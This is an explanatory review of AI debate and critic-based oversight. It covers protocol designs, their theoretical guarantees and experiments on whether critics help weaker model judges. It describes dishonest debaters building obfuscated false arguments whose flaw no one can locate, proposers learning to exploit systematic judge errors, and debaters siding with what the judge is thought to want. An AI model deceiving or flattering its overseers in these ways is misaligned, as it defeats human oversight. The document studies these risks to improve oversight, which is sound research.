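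Developers who tell a critic to disagree can also tell the judge to check the critic's claims. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), an examiner first records the facts about a piece of software without rating it. An advocate then argues for the highest score the record supports, and a challenger argues the opposite. The judge must check the challenger's findings against the record before accepting them. A similar judge would catch critic B, as long as the examiner had recorded whether the journal retracted the trial.

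A judge who knows the critic was told to disagree may also make the opposite mistake and discount everything the critic writes. Critic A's arithmetic is correct regardless of A's instructions, but the judge may dismiss it as nit-picking from someone who had to find a fault.

### What experiments with other labels found

Labels can change how a model responds to identical words. Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, gave three small models a question, their own previous answer and a conflicting answer from another agent. They measured the model's preference between the two answers as:

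m = log p(other agent's answer) − log p(own previous answer)

In one test, Batra and colleagues swapped the labels so that another agent's text appeared as the model's own earlier answer. In another, they described the other agent as a professor or an ordinary member of the public, with a strong or poor record on similar questions. The table converts the results into odds. Increasing m by 1 multiplies the odds of adopting the other answer by about 2.7.

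| Change of label | Qwen3.5 9B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 4 E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own text instead of another agent's | × 2.1 | × 3.0 | × 3.7 |
| Strong record instead of poor | × 1.8 | × 2.4 | × 6.7 |
| Professor instead of member of the public | × 1.1 | × 1.0 | × 2.2 |

Moving the text to a different place in the prompt changed the odds by less than 4%, so the effect of the first label didn't come from position.

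Other labels made little difference. In *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (2026), three models received wrong answers to questions they could answer correctly on their own. Only the label on the message changed. The table shows how often each model switched to a wrong answer on 64 to 70 questions.

| Label on the wrong answer | GPT-4o-mini | DeepSeek V3.2 | Kimi K2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
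| A teammate's draft | 26.6% | 15.6% | 4.3% |
| An unverified tool's draft | 25.0% | 12.5% | 4.3% |
| No source | 28.1% | 15.6% | 8.6% |
| A teammate's draft, with a reminder to put the evidence first | 25.0% | 10.9% | 5.7% |
| No message at all | 1.6% | 1.6% | 0% |

Receiving the message mattered far more than how it was labeled, and even labeling it "unverified" gave almost no protection. But the experiment used so few questions that it could have missed a difference of several points.

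In *Belief in Authority*, Choi, Kwon and colleagues (2026) came closest to testing roles. They took conversations in which two agents, both named "General Public", compared pairs of texts. Then they changed only the second agent's name to a title such as Judge, Expert or Attorney, and asked for each agent's verdict at several points.

With GPT-4o on one set of 80 examples, the first agent's opening verdict matched the second agent's verdict 91% of the time when both were members of the public, but only 54% of the time when the second agent was a Judge, although the conversation was the same. Choi and colleagues conclude that agents with titles hold their positions more firmly. The first agent didn't defer much more to a Judge than to another member of the public. By the fourth turn, agreement had risen by 8.7 points with the Judge and 7.5 points with the member of the public.

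None of these labels indicated that a critic had to disagree. No published experiment seems to have given model judges identical objections and varied only whether the critic was sincere or following orders. Researchers could run one by labelling the same mix of valid and false objections as assigned, as voluntary, or not at all. If judges upheld fewer valid objections with the "assigned" label, they would be discounting the critic. To test whether judges excuse falsehoods, researchers would also have to ask them to grade the critic, then compare the grades for false objections under each label.

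### Splitting the job between two graders

Until somebody runs that experiment, developers can avoid relying on its result by dividing the grading between two graders. The first decides whether each objection is true and relevant without seeing the critic's role, much as Giovannelli and Kent hide the debaters' assigned worldviews from their judge. The second knows the role and decides whether the critic did its job, with "no fault found" as an acceptable result. Critic B then fails with the first grader even if it does well with the second.

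*When Identity Skews Debate* (2025) gives some support for hiding labels. In its examples, debaters who could see which agent had written each answer sometimes deferred to another agent after reaching the right conclusion themselves. Without those labels, they paid more attention to the arguments. But these are selected examples, and the labels only identified the agents and didn't assign them opposing roles.

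Hiding the author's role from the grader may not work completely. Dietrich noticed that GPT-5.2 used the phrase "not verifiable as stated" so often that its texts were recognisable without a name. A text containing only objections probably reveals its author's role just as clearly.

Telling the judge how often the critic's past objections have been valid may be more useful, since all three of Batra and colleagues' models gave more weight to a track record than to a title. But the judge might then rely on the record instead of checking the objection. The same models trusted a professor with a poor record less than a source with no description, but a critic with a poor record can still be right about a drug trial.

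## Which debate rules help a true objection beat a false one?

A true objection is most likely to beat a false one when the rules narrow the dispute to one small claim that the judge can check. It also helps to let both sides reply and to make them commit to a position before arguing for it. But all these rules depend on the judge getting the final check right, and researchers have only partial remedies for a judge who keeps making the same mistake.

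*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) made the original case for a game in which two models answer a question and take turns making short statements. A person then decides which model gave the most true and useful information, so one model wins and the other loses. The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that holds, a critic can refute a false answer more easily than the proposer can defend it, and the proposer has the same advantage against a false objection. Models trained to win would then learn to be honest. Irving and colleagues treat the claim as an empirical one that may be true for some tasks and judges and false for others.

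### Narrowing a dispute to one claim

One of their examples is counting prime numbers. Suppose the judge can add small numbers and test whether a single number is prime, but has no time to test a whole range. The proposer says there are seven primes up to 16, when there are really six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). The debate could go like this:

1. The proposer has to divide its total between the two halves of the range. It says there are four primes from 1 to 8 and three from 9 to 16.
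2. The critic challenges the second half. The proposer says there are two primes from 9 to 12 and one from 13 to 16.
3. The critic challenges 9 to 12. The proposer says there is one prime in 9 and 10, and one in 11 and 12.
4. The critic challenges 9 and 10. The proposer says that 9 is prime and 10 isn't.
5. The critic challenges 9. The judge finds that 9 is 3 × 3, and the proposer loses.

The proposer can choose where to put the error but can't get rid of it, because the two counts must add up to the false total. If the proposer had correctly said six, the count for every smaller range could also have been correct. A critic who objected anyway would have ended up challenging a number that the proposer was right about. Doubling the range adds only one round, so a range of a billion numbers needs about 30 rounds.

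The debate is short because it follows a single line of argument. A debater who switches to another line concedes, and refuting one of the opponent's points is enough to win. Irving and colleagues expect some judges to find this unnatural. If a critic makes one moving point and one misleading point, and the proposer exposes the misleading one, the judge may still want to side with the critic. The judge's instructions therefore need to spell out the rule.

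### A judge who never slips

Complexity theory, which studies how much time and memory problems require, makes the argument precise. Irving and colleagues replace the person with an algorithm H that reaches its verdict in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length, such as its square. For a question q, the proposer is right in these cases:

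- with one statement: some x exists for which H(q, x) = 1
- with a statement and a reply: some x exists for which H(q, x, y) = 1, whatever reply y the critic chooses

Each further round adds another "some" or "whatever". If the number of rounds can also grow polynomially, perfect play settles every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. That class includes the prime count and perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns. Without a debate, the same judge could answer only questions that it can solve in polynomial time.

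The theorem makes strong assumptions about the judge and the debaters. The judge, H, always applies its rules correctly, and the designer may choose a different H for each problem. The debaters have unlimited computing power and always find the best move.

People are less reliable. They tend to judge an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion, which psychologists call belief bias. Following a single line of argument can make this worse. If a true objection rests on a premise that both debaters accept but the judge doesn't, neither debater has a reason to argue about the premise, and the objection may lose. Irving and colleagues think debate works if judges are good enough, but they don't know whether people are.

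### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

The critic in the prime example could count the primes in every range, so it always knew which half to challenge. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano (2020) tested debate with human debaters and judges on physics problems. They found that a dishonest debater can often build an argument whose flaw neither side can locate, which they call the obfuscated-arguments problem.

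Their simplest example is RSA-2048, a very long number made by multiplying two primes. A quick test shows that the number has factors, but finding them is extremely hard. Suppose the proposer says the number has no prime factors because there are none below some number X and none above it. The critic knows that at least one of these statements is false but not which one. Whichever statement it challenges, the proposer splits that range in two and makes the same claim about each part. A critic that could always choose correctly could factor the number.

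Barnes and Christiano think a judge might see through this argument, because searching for factors is clearly harder than running the test. But they also give a general recipe for defending a false claim F. The proposer picks a statement A that is about 50% likely to be true, and asserts both A and "if A, then F". The first assertion is false if A is false, and the second is false if A is true. The proposer then defends each assertion in the same way. After ten rounds of splitting, there are 1,024 assertions and exactly one is false, so a critic who picks one at random will almost always pick a true one.

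A critic may correctly object that a complicated argument contains a mistake without being able to find it. A dishonest critic could make the same objection to a sound argument, so judges who uphold such objections will reject long sound arguments, while judges who dismiss them will accept long false ones.

Sound arguments can look as suspicious as false ones. One honest argument in the physics experiments had around 30 claims when less than half of it was written out, and the judge often had to be at least 99% confident in individual claims to favour the honest side. Barnes and Christiano could construct hard-to-detect false arguments for every physics question they studied. They had no solution, but later researchers have proposed three partial ones.

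### Writing out every step

The first approach is to make the proposer write out every step of its argument, as in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023). The critic names one step it considers wrong, and the judge checks only that step. An honest debater can win with a polynomial amount of computation, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgments stays the same however long the argument is.

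People don't always agree, so a second version uses probabilities. Suppose the proposer is reviewing studies of whether caffeine helps students learn, and has been told to leave out studies with clear flaws. It leaves one out and estimates a 3/4 chance that a person would see a clear flaw in it. If the critic disputes this estimate, several people read the study. The proposer wins if the share who see a clear flaw is close enough to 3/4. Otherwise, the critic wins.

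This version needs a stability condition, because many small errors in the probabilities could add up to a wrong conclusion. The condition is:

change in the chance of the final answer < K × largest change in the chance of any single judgment

If K is 5 and no single judgment shifts by more than one percentage point, the final answer shifts by less than five percentage points. The number of human judgments grows with K², so the method saves little human effort on arguments where K is large. An honest proposer wins at least 60% of the time and a dishonest one at most 40%, and repeating the debate widens the gap.

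The main drawback is length. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) explains that an argument may be far too long to write out in a form people can judge, even if the model's own reasoning is short. For a large program, the proposer would have to document how and why every piece of the code works.

This protocol also doesn't correct a judge who makes the same mistake every time. If three quarters of readers wrongly see a flaw in a sound study, the proposer who predicts their mistake wins and the critic who defends the study loses. Brown-Cohen and colleagues allow for random variation in people's answers but leave open what to do when people consistently get certain questions wrong.

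### Putting a probability on each part

A critic might also be allowed to express doubt without locating the mistake. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the two sides different jobs:

1. The proposer answers the question and divides its argument into subclaims.
2. The critic estimates the probability that each subclaim is true.
3. The proposer chooses a subclaim whose probability it thinks is wrong, and says whether the estimate is too high or too low.
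4. They repeat the process with that subclaim until they reach one that the judge can decide directly.

In the last round, the proposer earns this amount and the critic loses it:

s × (v − p)

Here p is the probability the critic gives the claim, and v is 1 if the judge finds the claim true and 0 if not. The sign s is 1 if the proposer said the critic's estimate was too low and −1 if it said the estimate was too high. If the critic gives a true claim a probability of 0.5 and the proposer says that is too low, the proposer earns 0.5. Earlier rounds use a similar score, which compares the critic's estimate for a claim with what its estimates for the subclaims imply.

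In the argument with 1,024 assertions, one is false. Suppose for simplicity that the proposer presents them all at once. The critic gives each a probability of 1,023/1,024 and adds that exactly one is false, so its estimates still imply that the conclusion is wrong. The proposer can expect to gain almost nothing, whichever assertion it picks. A critic who knows only that the argument has a flaw can therefore win without pretending to know where it is. But one who exaggerates its doubts about a sound argument will usually lose points when the proposer picks a low estimate.

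The argument must also be stable. If each subclaim has at most a probability ε of differing from the truth, the chance that the conclusion changes must satisfy:

P(conclusion changes) ≤ ρ × ε

A low ρ means a conclusion can hold even if some of its evidence is wrong. Suppose a claim depends on whether most of 99 papers support it, and 66 do. At least 17 of the 66 would have to be wrong to reverse the majority. If 17 were made wrong at random, each of the 66 would have a 26% chance of being wrong and the conclusion would certainly change, so ρ is about 4. In a proof with 100 steps that must all be correct, one wrong step breaks the proof, so ρ is 100.

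An honest proposer whose argument is stable and made of claims it can answer earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average, where d is the number of times the debate moves down a level. If the proposer answers only a fraction c of questions correctly, a critic with somewhat more computing power can limit the proposer's average to about c/ρ^(d+1). An early version of the paper defined stability with conditional probabilities, which caused an error in the main theorem. The July 2026 version corrects the error.

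When an argument is unstable, the proposer loses on average even if it is right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the protocol provides no way to tell true unstable arguments from false ones. They suggest that proposers might give computer-checked proofs for mathematical claims and debate the rest. The guarantee also holds only on average over many questions, so the wrong side may still win on a particular one. Each extra subclaim in a step multiplies the computing power the critic may need by about eight, so every step can have only a few subclaims.

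A mistaken judge can reverse the rewards. If a critic correctly gives a false claim a probability of 0.1 and the judge calls it true, a proposer who said the estimate was too low gets a reward of 0.9. The proposer would then learn in training to look for claims that the judge gets wrong.

### Ruling out fragile arguments

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) uses the same stability condition in a simpler protocol. The proposer divides its claim into subclaims and says whether each is true. The critic calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in the subclaims, and the proposer loses immediately if the sensitivity is above a fixed limit ρ. Otherwise the critic picks a subclaim at random, using probabilities from the same calculation, and the process repeats until the judge rules on a single claim.

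In the example with 99 papers, if the conclusion is wrong, at least 17 of the 66 supporting papers must be wrong too. A critic who picks one of the 66 at random has at least a 26% chance of finding a wrong one. If only 50 papers supported the conclusion, one wrong paper would reverse it, and the critic's chance of finding it could be as low as 2%. In that case, the critic can object that the argument is too fragile. That objection follows from a calculation, so the judge doesn't need to be persuaded of it.

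If the proposer's answer is wrong, each debate catches it with a probability of at least 1/ρ^d, where d is the number of levels in the argument. With ρ = 4 and d = 3, that is 1/64, so about 190 debates are enough to catch a wrong answer 95% of the time. By comparison, checking every bottom-level claim in a three-level argument with 99 subclaims per step would mean checking 970,299 claims.

The guarantee holds for each question separately, and an honest proposer always wins if its argument is stable and it can answer every part. Li and colleagues also prove that any reliable method that only asks the judge questions needs a number of questions that grows at least in proportion to ρ^d, so no such method can do much better than theirs. They call their protocol instance-optimal in this sense.

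However, both guarantees assume that the judge rules correctly on the last claim. Suppose a judge wrongly rejects 1% of true final claims. An honest proposer would then lose at least one of 190 debates about 85% of the time, and under this rule a single loss means the answer is rejected. Repeating the debate makes false answers easier to catch, but it also makes an unreliable judge more likely to reject true ones.

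### When the judge keeps making the same mistake

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues warn in *Confirmation Bias* that the biases of human evaluators can lead to systematic mistakes in scalable oversight. In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Irving (2025) proposes a partial remedy of letting the critic override some of the judge's answers.

Suppose the developers believe that the judge is wrong on at most 1% of questions but don't know which ones. The rules can then let the critic replace the judge's answers to up to 1% of questions, chosen by the critic. If both sides have unlimited computing power, the proposer can win only with an argument that survives any such replacement. A proposer whose argument depends on one of the judge's errors should therefore lose, but so will a proposer with a true claim whose argument depends on a few of the judge's answers.

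It is hard to decide what the 1% is a share of. A judge might be wrong on only 1% of the questions people normally ask, but debaters trained to win may steer most of their debates towards the questions the judge gets wrong. Irving notes that developers can observe which questions debaters raise, but would still have to assume that the judge is reliable on them.

A commenter on the post also doubted that many true claims could survive the rule, because the questions that matter to any one debate are a tiny fraction of all possible questions, and the critic might be able to override every relevant answer. A reply suggested raising the limit until it starts to block useful work and then lowering it slightly, which would keep the system useful but wouldn't show that it was safe.

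In another comment, Irving describes debate as a faster way to evaluate an argument that would take far too long to examine in full. If the judge's biases would spoil even the full examination, a rule that only speeds it up won't fix the problem. Some protocols might still withstand certain kinds of bias.

### Evidence that debaters can't fake

For debates in ordinary language, developers can start with simpler rules. One is to let debaters show the judge evidence they can't alter. Irving and colleagues tested this with images of handwritten digits. Two players saw the whole image, and the judge, an image-recognition program, saw only the pixels they revealed. One player argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one. The players chose which pixels to reveal but couldn't change them.

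The judge recognised 59.4% of the digits from six random pixels. When the players took turns choosing the six pixels, the honest player won 88.9% of the games. The liar won the rest using only genuine pixels, because true evidence can mislead when it is selectively chosen.

The rules about evidence also affected which lies worked. The liars were especially good at passing off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues think it probably helped them that players could reveal only lit pixels, since the honest player couldn't point to a dark spot where an 8 would have a line. A critic has the same problem when it objects that something is missing but the rules let it quote only what is there.

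Checked quotations apply the idea to text. In experiments by Akbir Khan and colleagues in 2024, debaters had read a passage that the judge couldn't see, and could support their answers with quotations that software checked against it. Elasky and colleagues attribute debate's success in experiments with hidden passages to the evidence that debaters bring to the judge. Checking stops a critic from inventing a quotation, but not from quoting out of context. It also doesn't show that the passage is right, since a checker would confirm that the misprinted brochure dates the Eiffel Tower to 1899.

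*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) criticises this kind of experiment for creating an artificial gap between debaters and judge. When a stronger model objects to an answer in advanced physics, the judge may be able to read all the sources but not understand them, which makes quotations less useful.

Barnes and Christiano found that dishonest debaters also dodged checks by making ambiguous statements and later picking whichever meaning suited them. Their remedy is cross-examination, which lets the opponent question a copy of the debater saved when it made the statement. The copy has no access to anything said since, so the debater must either settle the details in advance or risk contradicting its copy.

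Another of Barnes and Christiano's rules discourages exaggerated confidence by scoring debaters on the logarithm of the probability they gave to what turns out to be the case. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true, and an honest debater says 98% while a dishonest one says 99.99%. If the winner were whoever gave the higher probability to the actual outcome, the dishonest debater would win 98% of the time. Under the logarithmic rule, the dishonest debater gains ln(0.9999/0.98), or about 0.02 points, over the honest one when the claim is true, but loses ln(0.02/0.0001), or about 5.3 points, when it is false. The dishonest debater does worse by about 0.09 points on average, so stating the true probability is the better strategy.

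### Who speaks last

The second speaker in a debate can answer the first and may also get the last word. In the digit game, the honest player did better when moving second. The table shows how often it won, depending on whether the liar had to name a digit before the game began.

| Rule | Honest player moves first | Honest player moves second |
|---|---|---|
| 4 pixels, liar names no digit | 51.0% | 68.4% |
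| 4 pixels, liar names a digit | 83.8% | 86.7% |
| 6 pixels, liar names no digit | 67.4% | 81.5% |
| 6 pixels, liar names a digit | 87.4% | 90.4% |

Making the liar commit to a digit reduced the advantage of moving second from at least 14 points to about 3. Without that commitment, the liar won if the judge chose any wrong digit, and could change its plan during the game. Requiring a critic to state its objection precisely at the start may help in the same way.

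Language models also do better when they speak second. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, had four models debate 145 questions, most of them moral dilemmas, with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge. When the debaters took turns instead of writing each round simultaneously, the second debater had a significant advantage. The questions had no agreed right answers, so this result doesn't show how often speaking last helps a false claim.

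Simultaneous turns also let the judge read the same arguments in both orders, which cancels out any preference for the first or second position. Carro and colleagues couldn't do this when debaters took turns, because the second debater's replies would have made no sense if read first.

A critic has to see an answer before objecting to it, so the answer and the first objection can't be submitted simultaneously. The proposer then needs a right of reply. Irving and colleagues give the example of a debate about where to go on holiday. One debater recommends Bali, and the other objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time. A judge who ruled at that point would reject Bali, but the first debater replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks, so the objection fails.

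Giving the proposer the last word could shift the unfair advantage from the critic to the proposer. Developers can check for this by asking the judge for an opinion after every statement. If the judge still changes sides each time somebody speaks, the debate hasn't settled the question and needs more rounds or a narrower claim. Irving and colleagues also suggest copying Go, where the second player receives 6.5 extra points to compensate. Developers could require the critic to win by a margin if it speaks last, but a margin that blocks false objections will also block some valid ones.

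### Must the critic disagree?

In the original game, both debaters may give the same answer, so neither is forced to lie. Irving and colleagues considered this an advantage because it avoids training a model to deceive. Many later experiments assign the debaters opposite sides instead.

Carro and colleagues tested how arguing against its own belief affects a model's persuasiveness. They asked GPT-4o, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each question five times, then reworded it, and kept only the questions on which no model changed its view. They treated these stable views as the models' beliefs. Models were more persuasive when they argued for what they believed than against it. A critic assigned to attack an answer it considers right may therefore make a weaker case, which is useful if the answer is right.

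The judge's own views may partly explain this result. Claude 3.5 Haiku probably shares many moral views with the four debaters, and a judge who already agrees with a position is easier to persuade of it. If so, a critic who shares the judge's mistaken belief would have the same advantage.

When GPT-5 compared pairs of arguments by the same model, it gave higher ratings to those that went against the model's beliefs, particularly for clarity and relevance. A critic forced to argue against its beliefs may therefore write a good objection that still fails to persuade, and judges who score objections on their writing could reward the wrong critic.

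Letting models choose which side to defend created a different problem. When Carro and colleagues told models that the judge's opinions conflicted with theirs, the models tended to choose the judge's side over their own. A critic that is free to agree might likewise agree with whatever it thinks the judge wants to hear, and the judge could mistake this for independent support.

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* goes further by borrowing from mediation. The two parties can agree or identify the specific point on which they still differ, which leaves the judge less to decide. This suits cases where most of a critic's objections would be minor. But agreement between two copies of the same model is weak evidence, because they may share a mistake.

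Forced disagreement ensures that the judge always hears a case against the answer, even when the critic would otherwise have missed the fault or chosen to keep quiet. But the judge also hears more false objections, and can no longer treat an honest, careful critic's decision to object as evidence of a fault.

Critics may also get too little practice at objecting once they are free to agree. Irving and colleagues worry about a cycle in which both models learn to be honest, forget how to point out lies because they no longer encounter any, and then lose to a model that starts lying again. They also argue against rewarding both models whenever both seem honest, since the two could agree on the same lie.

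## When does hearing a critic make a judge more accurate?

Hearing a critic makes a judge more accurate mainly when the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. Checking the critic's claims probably also helps the judge, but the evidence for that is weaker.

The early experiments gave mixed results. In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues published two studies in which people debated hard questions about long texts, with one round of argument in the first study and two in the second. According to Kenton and colleagues, the debates didn't make judges significantly more accurate in either study. Michael and colleagues had more success in 2023 with questions about science-fiction stories that the judges couldn't read. Judges were right in 84% of debates between people and 74% of consultancies. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate had no advantage over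 consultancy.

In 2024, Kenton and colleagues tested debate on nine tasks, with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the debater and equal or weaker models as judges. Debate beat consultancy on every task. It clearly helped judges do better than they did alone only when the debaters had an article that the judge couldn't see, and it had little or no advantage when nothing was hidden. Judges who read the article themselves did better than those who relied on the debate.

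The hidden text explains much of the difference. Michael and colleagues' judges started within five points of even odds in 91% of debates, so almost any genuine quotation gave them new information. A consultant could withhold inconvenient passages, which caused 52% of the errors in human consultancies, but an opponent could reveal them. When a judge can see everything, a critic is useful only if it notices a fault that the judge would miss.

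### Five pairs of models

Elasky and colleagues tested critics in this harder situation, where the judge sees the whole problem and the proposed answer. In each of five pairs, a stronger model acted as both proposer and critic, and a weaker model from the same family acted as judge. Three pairs worked on 976 programming-contest problems, and the other two on 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which a model must infer the rule that turns one coloured grid into another. Working alone, the stronger models solved 61% to 74% of the tasks and the judges solved 13% to 65%.

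The critic read the answer and decided whether to agree with it. Proposer and critic then made two speeches each, and the judge ruled on the answer. In consultancy, the proposer defended its own answer. Elasky and colleagues also tried showing the judge only the answer, or the answer and the critic's opening assessment. The table gives the judges' macro-F1, including figures from the June 2026 update of the team's post *When does debate help a weak judge?*

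| Proposer and critic | Judge | Answer alone | Consultancy | Answer and critic's opening | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash (puzzles) | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 (puzzles) | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B (code) | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B (code) | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
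| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B (code) | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.74 |

Debate beat consultancy by 14 to 16 points with the Gemini, Claude and larger Qwen pairs. It made no detectable difference with gpt-oss or the smaller Qwen pair, although the experiment could have missed a gain of 3 to 5 points.

Most of the improvement over consultancy came from accepting fewer wrong answers. The next table shows each type of error as a share of all verdicts for the three judges that improved.

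| Judge | Error | Answer alone | Consultancy | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | Accepts a wrong answer | 13.3% | 18.3% | 8.3% |
| | Rejects a right answer | 10.8% | 0.8% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Accepts a wrong answer | 16.0% | 27.7% | 18.5% |
| | Rejects a right answer | 21.0% | 2.5% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Accepts a wrong answer | 17.0% | 16.0% | 8.7% |
| | Rejects a right answer | 4.7% | 3.5% | 3.4% |

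False acceptances were 7.3 to 10.0 points lower in debate than in consultancy. But on the puzzles, consultancy had raised them, because a proposer's explanation makes a wrong rule look convincing. Claude Opus 4.5 accepted slightly more wrong answers in debate than when it saw the answer alone. Its gain over working alone came from no longer rejecting right answers, probably because the critic agreed with them, which a critic required to object every time couldn't have done.

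Debate's advantage over consultancy also depended on the judge's instructions. The original prompt told judges to distrust the proposer's defence and trace the code themselves. With a simpler prompt, Qwen3.5-35B scored 0.77 instead of 0.69 in consultancy and about the same in debate, so debate's advantage fell from 14 points to 7.

The sceptical instructions seem to have encouraged the judge to report faults that weren't there. It rejected one correct program for overwriting the last item in a list, although the line before prevented this and both the proposer and the critic had described the code correctly. But the simpler prompt lowered gpt-oss-20B's scores, and debate still gave that judge no advantage.

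### A critic who knows better than the judge

A critic's decision to agree or disagree is also a verdict on the answer, so its macro-F1 can be compared with the judge's. Based on the published counts, the Gemini critic scored 0.90, Claude 0.74 and the larger Qwen model 0.86, about 0.12 to 0.20 higher than their judges scored from the answer alone. The gpt-oss critic scored 0.73, below its judge's 0.79, and the smaller Qwen critic matched its judge.

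In the three pairs that improved, debate raised the judge's score to within about three points of the critic's, so none of these judges became much more accurate than its critic.

To help a judge, a critic has to be better than the judge at checking answers. A more familiar explanation is that critics help because checking an answer is easier than producing one, but that isn't enough. All the stronger models here were better at checking than solving, with 60% to 74% of tasks solved and 76% to 91% of answers classified correctly, yet two of the pairs gained nothing.

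The best evidence for this comes from changing only the judge. Elasky and colleagues gave the larger Qwen pair's transcripts to Qwen3.5-122B, which had also written them. It scored 0.81 in consultancy, compared with 0.69 for the smaller judge, and almost the same as the smaller judge in debate. Debate's advantage over consultancy fell from 14 points to 3. With the simpler prompt, it fell to 2 points, a difference that could be due to chance.

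### Claims to check or testimony to summarise

A judge can check an objection for itself, by stepping through the code or working out the puzzle's rule again. Or it can treat the objection as testimony, summarising what each side said and deciding whom to believe. To tell the two apart, Elasky and colleagues had Claude Opus read transcripts and record whether the judge had done any work of its own. The table shows the share of correct verdicts in which the judge had done so.

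| Judge | Answer alone | Consultancy | Answer and critic's opening | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 78% | 88% | 100% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 94% | 99% | 97% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 67% | 82% | 16% | 31% |
| Qwen3-4B | 61% | 67% | 25% | 53% |

The judges that became more accurate checked nearly every time. The other two checked less after hearing a critic, and gpt-oss-20B mostly stopped checking. Elasky and colleagues conclude that a critic helps only if it classifies answers better than the judge does and the judge checks the critic's objections.

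The experiment can't show that a better critic and a judge who checks are both necessary, because three pairs had both and two had neither. A judge who copied every decision of the Gemini critic would have scored 0.90 without checking anything. To find out whether checking matters, researchers would need to pair a strong critic with a judge who doesn't check.

Later figures give more reason to doubt the judges' independence. In the June update, Elasky and colleagues compared judges' recall when the critic was right and when it was wrong. Recall fell from 0.875 to 0.466 for the larger Qwen pair, although Claude had credited the judge in that pair with checking 98% of the time. It fell from 0.903 to 0.564 for gpt-oss and from 0.775 to 0.522 for the smaller Qwen pair. Some of the drop is to be expected, since critics make more mistakes on harder questions, but Elasky and colleagues now think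 the judges are probably "just rubber stamping" their critics.

A judge who upholds every objection can look fair if the critic seldom makes false ones. According to the published counts, the critic was wrong in about 3% of its disagreements with the proposer in the Gemini pair, 8% in the Claude pair, 15% in the larger Qwen pair, 17% in the gpt-oss pair and 33% in the smaller Qwen pair. Such a judge would rarely wrong the proposer in the Gemini pair, but would do so in a third of disagreements in the smaller Qwen pair. A gain in accuracy therefore doesn't show that a judge can recognise a false objection.

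False objections were more common on code than on puzzles. Elasky and colleagues think this is because a judge can check an invented puzzle rule against several worked examples, while a false account of what a program does can sound plausible to a judge who isn't running it. In one debate, the critic traced a correct program but forgot a step that updates a counter, and concluded that the program would print −1 instead of 3. When the proposer pointed out the missing step, the critic repeated its trace.

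### Two transcripts

Elasky and colleagues published full transcripts of some debates, and the transcripts don't always match the paper's summaries. One success involves a program that must build a tree, a diagram that branches from a single root. The user gives the number of points, n, and a total, s. A point's size is the number of points below it plus one for the point itself, and the sizes must add up to s.

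The total is smallest when every other point hangs directly from the root. The root then has size n and the remaining n − 1 points each have size 1, so the total is 2n − 1. The proposer's program was wrong because it treated only totals below n as too small.

Without a critic, the judge, Qwen3.5-35B, tried the examples from the problem and one trivial case, then accepted the program. After the debate, it tried three points with a total of 3. No tree has that total, because the smallest possible is 5, but the program answered "Yes" and printed a tree whose sizes added up to 5, so the judge rejected it.

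The paper credits the critic with pointing out the minimum of 2n − 1, but in the transcript the critic's official verdict agrees with the proposer. The critic works out the minimum in its visible reasoning and realises that the program may be wrong, then goes back to defending the program because it was instructed not to abandon its position. The judge rejects both the program and the critic's verdict.

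In the published puzzle case, the judge also reached the right verdict when the critic did not. The critic suspected that the proposer had wrongly copied the starting grid into a second corner, but dropped the point and agreed with the answer. The judge, Claude Opus 4.5, then found that the starting grid appeared only once in every example and rejected the answer. A judge who copied the critic's verdict would have been wrong in both cases, so these judges did at least some checking of their own.

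In the published failure, the task is to block points on a grid so that no path leads from inside a circle of radius n to outside it. The proposer's program rounds n up to a power of two and multiplies by four. This gives the right answers for the three examples in the problem (4, 8 and 16 for radii of 1, 2 and 3), but for a radius of 4 it gives 16 instead of 20.

The critic correctly said the program was wrong but gave a false reason. It misquoted the program as multiplying n itself by four, and claimed it would print 12 for a radius of 3 and 0 for a radius of 0. The judge, gpt-oss-20B, read the code, saw that it prints 16 and 1, and dismissed the objection. After testing the program against the proposer's own formula, the judge accepted it with 99% confidence.

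The program in the transcript does contain a special case for n = 0, although Elasky and colleagues describe the judge as inventing it and ignoring a correct counterexample. The judge correctly rejected the critic's objection but still accepted a wrong answer. Trusting the critic would have led to the right verdict, because the answer had a different fault that checking the objection did not reveal.

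### More speeches and more advocates

Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's opening assessment. In the three pairs that improved, judges gave the same verdict with and without the later speeches on 94% to 99% of questions. For the larger Qwen pair, leaving out those speeches cut the cost per problem from 6 cents to about 2. With Qwen3-4B as judge, the later speeches changed 132 of 988 verdicts, 104 of them towards accepting the answer, but barely affected accuracy.

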